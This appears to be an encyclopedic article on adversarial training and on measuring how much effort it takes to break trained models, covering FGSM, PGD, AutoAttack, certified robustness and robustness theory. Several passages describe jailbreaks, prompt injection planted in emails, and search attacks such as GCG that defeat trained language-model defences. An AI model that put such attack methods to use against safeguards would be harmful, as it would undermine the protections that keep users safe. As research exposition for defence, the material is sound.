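# Adversarial training and the effort needed to attack a trained model

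## What adversarial training does and what counts as a successful attack

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters the model's inputs to make it fail, and the model then learns from the altered inputs and their correct answers. The method was first developed for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that such classifiers misread pictures after changes too small for a person to see. Producing each altered picture took too much computation for training on them to be practical. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method practical by introducing a way to produce them with little computation.

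Adversarial training is still the dominant defence, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Researchers have also applied it to language models, where a failure might be giving a harmful answer or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. Attacks on the trained models succeed less often or take more effort, but some still succeed. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless it states how large a change to the input, how many attempts, or how much computing or money an attack needs.

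### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input, within stated limits, to cause a model to fail. The limits come from a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and know, and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture with another.

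A common threat model for image classifiers lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. This maximum is the perturbation budget, ε, measured here in L∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also attacked models under L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, and L0, the number of pixels that differ. None of these distances matches human perception well. Carlini and colleagues defend using them because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though a model that withstands them may still fail.

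The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack they see only its outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing a defence against non-adaptive attacks, on the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

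Language models don't fit this scheme well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the distance limit on images exists because replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack if the model answers "dog", which is then correct. A jailbreak, an input that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, has no such natural limit. The model should withhold the harmful answer whatever the input looks like, so the attacker may write anything.

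Researchers can still limit where the attacker's text goes and how many tries the attacker gets. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, study prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Their attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data but cannot change either, has no access to the weights, and in the main tests gets up to 800 attempts per task. In these tests, fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trained a model on simple injections from a fixed template, succeeded on 1.8% of test cases, but a search that kept refining its attempts succeeded on 89.1%. Chen and colleagues trained the same model against searched attacks, with a modified training objective, and reduced the search's success rate to 12.3%.

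Deciding whether an attack on a language model has succeeded takes work. The benchmark behind those figures counts an attack as successful if the model's reply contains a word taken to signal success. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 replies and found that this rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. They instead counted a success only when all nine verdicts from three judging models agreed, and this rule matched their own reading in every case.

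### A linear example

A tiny change to each input number can flip a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier takes 100 numbers, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total, its score, is above zero. If an input scores 0.5, an attacker who lowers every number by 0.06 reduces the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the answer becomes "no". Lowering every number by 0.05 brings the score exactly to zero, so an attacker limited to changes smaller than 0.05 per number cannot flip this answer.

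Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that changing each of n inputs by ε moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays small. With 1,000 inputs of the same weight and the same score of 0.5, the boundary would fall to 0.005. A photograph has far more than 1,000 values.

The changes have to push the score in the same direction. If each of the 100 numbers moved up or down by 0.06 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by only about 0.06. A shift of 0.5 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean. A classifier can therefore pass any practical test with random noise and still fail immediately against an attacker.

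### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one expression, usually called the min-max objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an input, y is its correct label, and δ is a perturbation from S, the set that the threat model allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's weights. The inner part is an attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible. E averages the result over the data. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to make that average as low as possible. Ordinary training is the same thing with δ fixed at zero.

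In practice the two parts alternate. The algorithm attacks the current model on a batch of inputs, updates the weights on the altered inputs with their original labels, then attacks again because the model has changed. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates lower the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

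For the linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 10 in the example, so a budget of 0.03 lowers the score by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. Training on this reduced score favours classifiers whose scores are high relative to the sum of their absolute weights.

The objective for language models has an extra term. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives a version with two parts. The first trains the model on harmful requests in their most effective wording, making a safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely. The second trains it on ordinary requests and their normal answers, because otherwise the model could meet the objective by refusing everything.

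### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues' cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), approximates the inner maximum in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that rate, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, and it is the same move as in the example above, but on a neural network its strength depends on how close to linear the loss stays all the way to the edge of the budget.

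Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes that assumption over much shorter distances:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
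5. Return to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, each round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

and counts as one iteration. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 iterations of step size 2 and a budget of 8, all on the 0-to-255 scale. Since every iteration needs its own pass forward and back through the network, training of this kind costs roughly eight times as much as ordinary training.

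PGD's extra iterations make a great difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on FGSM images and cut its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%. But they tested the classifier with the same attack they had used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% of PGD images, because it had learned features specific to FGSM, a weak attack.

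PGD only approximates the inner maximum. The loss has many local maxima over the allowed perturbations, and PGD moves towards one near its starting point for a limited number of steps. Because the gradient gives only the local slope, PGD can't tell whether a higher maximum exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

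That is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks but much weaker evidence about other attacks. Their own digit classifier seemed to resist large L2 perturbations when attacked with PGD, but an attack that used no gradients showed that it was far more fragile. They suspected gradient masking, in which successful perturbations exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them.

### Searching over text

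A pixel can get brighter by any small amount, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed set, with nothing in between. Gradients still exist because a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. But a small step along the gradient usually produces numbers that don't correspond to any token.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) gets around this by using the gradient only as a rough guide. According to the outline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), each round uses the gradient to shortlist promising single-token replacements and carries the best one into the next round. Finding the best one requires running the model on the candidates, so an iteration of GCG takes many model runs, while an iteration of PGD takes one. Other searches need no gradients and have a second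 language model propose rewordings. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of discrete search as so inefficient that it is close to random guessing, and they report that the strongest attacks on language models often came from human experts.

All this makes the inner part of the min-max objective very slow to compute. According to Chen and colleagues, the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one minute of processor time per training example. They used a second language model for the attacks instead, with up to 240 attempts per example, and needed 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors to train a fairly small model. Running PGD on the embeddings takes less computation, but the results match no real text, so it is not obvious why this should protect against attacks that use real text. Fu and Wang proved, for a much simplified model, that training with a larger perturbation radius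 in the embeddings lowers a bound on the error under attacks on the actual input. Chen and colleagues tried embedding attacks for prompt injection and did not find them effective, so whether the method works may depend on the kind of attack.

### Three ways to measure robustness

The most common measure is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a fixed budget. Attack success rate, as defined in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026), counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and is the share of those that the attack causes it to misclassify. Because the denominators differ, the two rates need not add up to 100%. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack flips 450 of those, robust accuracy is 45% (450 of 1,000) and the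 attack success rate is 50% (450 of 900).

A second approach is to look for the smallest successful perturbation instead of fixing a budget, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks do. For the linear example, the smallest size is 0.05 in L∞ distance and 0.5 in L2 distance. The L2 value is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1. Measuring the smallest perturbation can reveal differences between models that a single budget misses, since two models can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 even if only one of them fails on most images at 2/255.

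Effort to break measures how hard the attacker had to work, which neither number does. It counts the iterations, queries (inputs sent to the model), compute, time or money an attack uses up to its first success. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same forbidden request. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, which hides the tenfold difference in effort. Classical computer security has long rated systems by this quantity, called the "work factor".

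*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes the same criticism and gives slower successes a lower score. But a success that uses the whole budget still scores 0.8, compared with 1 for an immediate success, so the result is still mostly a success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues go further and count FLOPs (individual floating-point arithmetic operations), which puts very different attacks on one scale regardless of hardware. A FLOP count still doesn't include the hours people spent inventing the attack.

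### What a failed attack proves

All of these measurements depend on the attack used. Suppose PGD leaves 460 of 1,000 images correctly classified. The other 540 are certain failures, because the model misclassifies either the original or an altered version of each one. A longer run or a different attack might also cause it to misclassify some of the 460. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 46%, and it could be far lower.

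The other two measures, perturbation size and query count, can also overstate the effort an attack needs. The smallest perturbation that works may be smaller than the one an attack finds, and an attack that succeeds after 800 queries may have needed fewer. Even if an attack fails after 800 queries, a better attacker may need only three. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to run several very different attacks and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

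A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance of a particular input changes the model's answer. As Jung and Szyller note, a single counterexample refutes it. One more successful attack does not contradict a robust accuracy of 46%, however, because that figure already allows for failures.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such guarantees by voting. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label wins clearly enough, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

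R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, the radius comes to about 0.5. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee carries a small, adjustable chance of error.

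On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier was provably correct for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and, with other settings, for 12% at radius 3. These distances are small, since a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels lets each value change by only about a third of one brightness step. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes certificates as conservative lower bounds on the true robust radius, so an image without a certificate may still be safe.

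An image classifier's true robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a certificate and the share that has survived every attack so far, and the gap can be wide. The certificates cover only the images that someone checked and only the stated distance. Rando and colleagues see little hope of even such limited proofs for language models, because the attacker's options have no clear limit and "harmful" has no formal definition. That leaves only the attacks people have tried, each of which can only set an upper bound on a model's robustness.

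## What theory says about the perturbations that remain

Theorists have proved that, for certain kinds of artificial data, some adversarial perturbations must remain no matter how a model learns. The reasons differ from proof to proof, and each proof relies on assumptions that photographs or text may not satisfy.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which very high ordinary accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

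With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. If the reliable feature is right only 95% of the time, ordinary training can achieve higher accuracy by relying on the weak ones.

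An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class. The reliable feature keeps its sign, because its value is +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 is too small to reverse it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that under this threat model any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

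δ · p / (1 − p)

The proof needs only the attack just described. Let A be the classifier's ordinary error rate on inputs whose first feature matches the label, and B its ordinary error rate on inputs whose first feature is wrong. Then

pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ

Now take an input with label +1 and a first feature of +1, and reverse its weak features. The result looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong first feature. The classifier is right about the attacked input only if it answers +1, which would be an error on the unaltered one. Averaged over both labels, it is therefore right on a share B of attacked inputs whose first feature matches the label and, by the same reasoning, on a share A of the rest. Its accuracy under this attack is

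pB + (1 − p)A

Since p is at least one half, this can't exceed p / (1 − p) times the ordinary error rate, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier can reach it by ignoring the weak features. More data would not change these bounds, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task itself.

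For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training in this setting gives more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p with or without an attack. Two recent papers report similar conflicts in other settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training reduces a simplified transformer's ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast errors shrink as data accumulate, and shows that for a range of attack budgets, no method can achieve the best possible worst-case rate for both ordinary errors and errors under attack.

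Photographs may or may not resemble the constructed task. No classifier can be both robust and more than 99% accurate on that task, yet people seem to recognise slightly altered pictures without trouble. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

Their own CIFAR-10 networks only partly fit the theorem. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9%. The drop in ordinary accuracy is consistent with the theorem. But attacks do no further damage after adversarial training in the constructed task, while on CIFAR-10 they still lower the network's accuracy by nearly 38 points. The conflict between reliable and weak features doesn't explain those remaining perturbations.

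### Learning robustly takes more examples

A shortage of training data might explain the perturbations that remain. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task for which a robust classifier exists but is harder to learn than an ordinary one. The task has two classes of points in d dimensions, one normally distributed around θ and the other around −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to the fourth root of d.

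One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. To reach 99% robust accuracy, except at very small budgets, the same method needs a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do well with far fewer examples than this. If the number is smaller by a factor that grows only as the logarithm of d, the expected robust accuracy is barely above one half, which a classifier could get by always giving the same answer.

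The reason is that an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.25. A classifier learned from one example gives new inputs a typical score of 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. The attacker can lower the score by a quarter of that sum, roughly 10,200, which is more than the typical score.

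Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, which mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs but not under attack. The weights' absolute values now add up to about 21,500, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

Robust accuracy takes four examples here, and that number grows with d, while ordinary accuracy still takes only one. At a fixed budget, an input with a hundred times as many values requires about ten times as many examples.

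Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified its training images even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images, so its accuracy carried over to new images much better than its resistance to attack did.

Perturbations that fool the network can remain after adversarial training because the training searches for them only around the training images. A large network can bend its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, to leave a safe margin around each of these images. The training objective doesn't directly control how close the boundary is to images the network has never seen. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved that training on the neighbourhoods around training images uses data inefficiently.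 If the real data lie on a thin surface inside a space of many dimensions, a perturbation can leave the surface in many directions, and the classifier has to be right along all of them.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a task in which every input value is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can again learn robustly from a single example. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a similar rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the data they needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

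The bound might also not apply to real photographs because they contain less noise than the theorem assumes, or because a network's design already includes useful knowledge about images. The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of extra pictures CIFAR-10 would need. The scaling experiments discussed later address that question.

### Blind spots away from the training data

If adversarial training mainly protects the neighbourhoods of its training examples, attacks should succeed more often on test images further from those examples. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this on adversarially trained networks. It measured each test image's average distance to its five nearest training images in a network's internal representation, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of resemblance.

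Attack success rates tended to rise with this distance on all three datasets tested: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. CIFAR-10 had both the largest average distance and the highest attack success rate, 37.9%, compared with 9.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary accuracy doesn't account for the difference, since it was about the same on CIFAR-10 (87.0%) as on Fashion-MNIST (86.1%).

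They then looked for "blind spots", inputs that a model classifies correctly but that are easy to attack. They reduced the contrast of MNIST digits to 70% and made the black background grey. Accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 98.2% to 98.1%, but the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 99.95%, even though the largest change allowed to any pixel was cut from 0.3 to 0.21 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 1) to allow for the lower contrast.

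The result is compatible with the robustness originally measured on MNIST, because greying the background changes black pixels by 0.3, the entire original budget, before the attack begins. The size of the effect also depends on the setting. When Zhang and colleagues reduced contrast to 90% and added no grey, attacks succeeded on 75.2% of images with the full budget and 15.2% with the budget reduced in proportion.

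It is also unclear whether distance from the training data is the cause. By Zhang and colleagues' own measure, the altered digits were hardly any further away than the originals. The rounding result suggests that the network may instead have learned a filter that ignores brightness below 0.3. Such a filter would remove every allowed change to a black pixel but would not give the same protection to a pixel that is already grey, so a grey background would defeat it.

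Robustness measured on one set of test images may not carry over to slightly different ones. Similarly, training a language model against attack text in one position may not protect it when the text appears elsewhere.

### Errors close to most points

More data would not necessarily remove every perturbation. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that in a space of many dimensions even a few ordinary errors can lie close to almost every data point. Their data were points spread evenly over two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to identify which sphere a point came from.

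Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of the inner sphere. These errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a round cap at a pole. On a three-dimensional sphere, the cap would begin 98% of the way from the equator to the pole, measured along the axis, and most points would be far from it.

In 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore has to begin only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then also about 0.10, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer still. In general, for accuracy p on n-dimensional data, the average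 distance is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Better accuracy helps only slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises the estimate from about 0.10 to about 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from spheres in 500 dimensions, then tested it on 20 million new points and found no errors. A version of PGD that kept each point on its sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points.

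This argument applies to every classifier except one that makes no errors, and one of their simpler networks reached that point when it had unlimited training data. On the spheres, a classifier therefore becomes robust by lowering its ordinary error rate, while in Tsipras and colleagues' task raising ordinary accuracy above 95% destroys robustness. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that the two results use different definitions of an error. The geometric argument compares the classifier's answer with the true class of the altered input, whereas Tsipras and colleagues compare it with the label of the original input. The definitions agree when small changes never alter the true class.

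Photographs do not lie evenly on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. For a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images, the chance that a random member is misclassified or has a successful L2 perturbation of size ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

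Here U measures how concentrated the class is. If the images are spread evenly over the whole space, U is 1 and the formula gives more than 99.9% at ε = 1. Real classes occupy a tiny part of the space, so U may be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. The same formula holds for L∞ distance, but at the common limit of 8/255 its value is below zero even when U = 1, so it guarantees nothing there either.

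A large number of pixels is not enough by itself to make a classifier vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to image size. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of input values. They attributed the difference partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

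Measurements on real images suggest that geometric limits leave classifiers considerable room to become more robust. Gilmer and colleagues found a region containing 1% of MNIST images at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the rest, so the geometry of MNIST would allow a classifier with 1% error to keep its errors that far away. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the limit on robustness for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, in most settings, found that the best adversarially trained models fell far short of it. These limits are therefore probably not the main reason attacks on those models succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, also expresses doubt that geometry alone explains practical attacks.

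### Finding a perturbation that exists

Even when a successful perturbation exists, an attacker still has to find it. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether one exists within a given size limit is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type built from sums, multiplications and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Anyone can check a proposed perturbation quickly by running the network, but no known method can quickly decide for every such network whether one exists.

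Finding a perturbation that changes a ReLU network's answer can be hard because these networks can represent any formula of true-or-false logic. One can build a network whose answer changes only if the perturbation encodes a solution to the formula, and finding such solutions is a standard hard problem. Showing that no such perturbation exists is also hard, since it means ruling out every candidate. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact method that proved some robustness properties of small aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLU units each, but the method is slow in the worst case.

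If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, finding weights that make a network robust is harder still. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, while the defender needs weights for which every perturbation fails. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is one reason attackers have so often defeated new defences.

These results are about the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to contain logic puzzles. Trained networks may be much easier to attack. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Marro and Lombardi compared the exact smallest perturbation with the best one found by a pool of seven ordinary attacks. The one found by the attacks was only 2% to 5% larger on average.

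Can a defender make the search hard on purpose? Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that this is possible for some tasks. They start with a classifier that has small successful perturbations and change the task in three steps:

1. Each input comes with a short digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce.
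2. It also comes with the public key for checking the signature, stored with so much redundancy that an attacker within the budget cannot replace it.
3. The classifier checks the signature and gives its usual answer if the signature is valid. Otherwise it reports tampering.

An attacker who alters the input now needs a valid signature for the altered version. With unlimited computing power, they could try every possible signature, and because signatures are short, the total change would stay small. Successful perturbations therefore still exist, but finding one in a feasible amount of time would require forging a signature, which is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Garg and colleagues also constructed a task in which the classifier must always give an answer and cannot report tampering. The classifier's error rate on this task is almost zero against attackers with limited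 computing power and about one half against unlimited ones.

The protection here comes from cryptographic signatures that a classifier can check, which ordinary photographs don't have. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. They cite a proof that an attacker can efficiently find small perturbations for some other data, in which every input value is independent of the rest.

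### Why the theorems give no cost

Even when perturbations are guaranteed to exist, the amount of computing needed to find one can vary widely. In Garg and colleagues' task, finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. Zhang and colleagues note that 20 iterations of PGD reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 87% to below 50%.

The hardness results don't separate these cases either. They describe how worst-case computation grows with network size, so they don't give the computation needed to attack a particular network, whose size and weights are fixed. Even a proof that an attack runs in polynomial time would allow running times from less than a second to many years. The formulas for data and distance describe how many examples a learner needs or how near an error lies, but not how many steps an attacker takes to reach the error.

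The effort needed also depends on what the attacker can see. A perturbation that PGD finds in 20 iterations with access to the gradients might take thousands of queries to find for someone who sees only the model's answers. For language models, there is usually no perturbation budget to put into the formulas. To learn how much effort it takes to break a given network, someone has to attack it and count the iterations or queries.

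## Attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers

Researchers usually test adversarially trained image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust for each model. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because many researchers had overestimated the robustness of their defences by testing them with PGD alone, often with settings that didn't suit the model. AutoAttack still succeeds on a large share of images against the best-known adversarially trained networks, and most of those successes take very little computation.

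### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that choice. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, so the attack searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

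The two versions of APGD try to increase different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, which the standard conversion turns into a probability of 87% for the top class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not change the network's answers, but the other two classes would share a probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard computer arithmetic rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

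The other version avoids this problem with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the first class is correct, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do 500, 300 and 100. The value is positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a slightly modified form that targets one wrong class at a time, with a separate run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

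The FAB attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and it also targets nine wrong classes in turn. Square Attack needs no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the model's scores toward a misclassification.

Croce and Hein's results for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly, were as follows:

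| Attack | Limit per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 iterations | 44.75% |
| APGD with DLR | 900 iterations | 44.28% |
| FAB | 900 iterations | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 53.10% |
| All four combined | | 44.04% |

The combined figure is the lowest because AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and they succeed on slightly different images. But the overlap is large. Of the 4,310 images that the four attacks broke between them, APGD with cross-entropy broke 4,239 within its 100 iterations. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an even larger overlap for its own adversarially trained networks, where FAB and Square Attack broke no images that APGD had not.

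On other models, a single attack can fail almost completely. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the tests on submitted models themselves, with fixed limits on the perturbation, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ distance and 0.5 in L2 distance. Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, which saves computation.

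The leaderboard accepts only models that have usable gradients, always produce the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The ranking therefore leaves out randomised defences and others that need a specially designed attack.

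AutoAttack is the same for every model rather than adaptive, so it can overestimate robustness even for models that meet the rules. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points further than the gradient-based attacks do. Gradient-based attacks have more information than Square Attack and should do better, so this result suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

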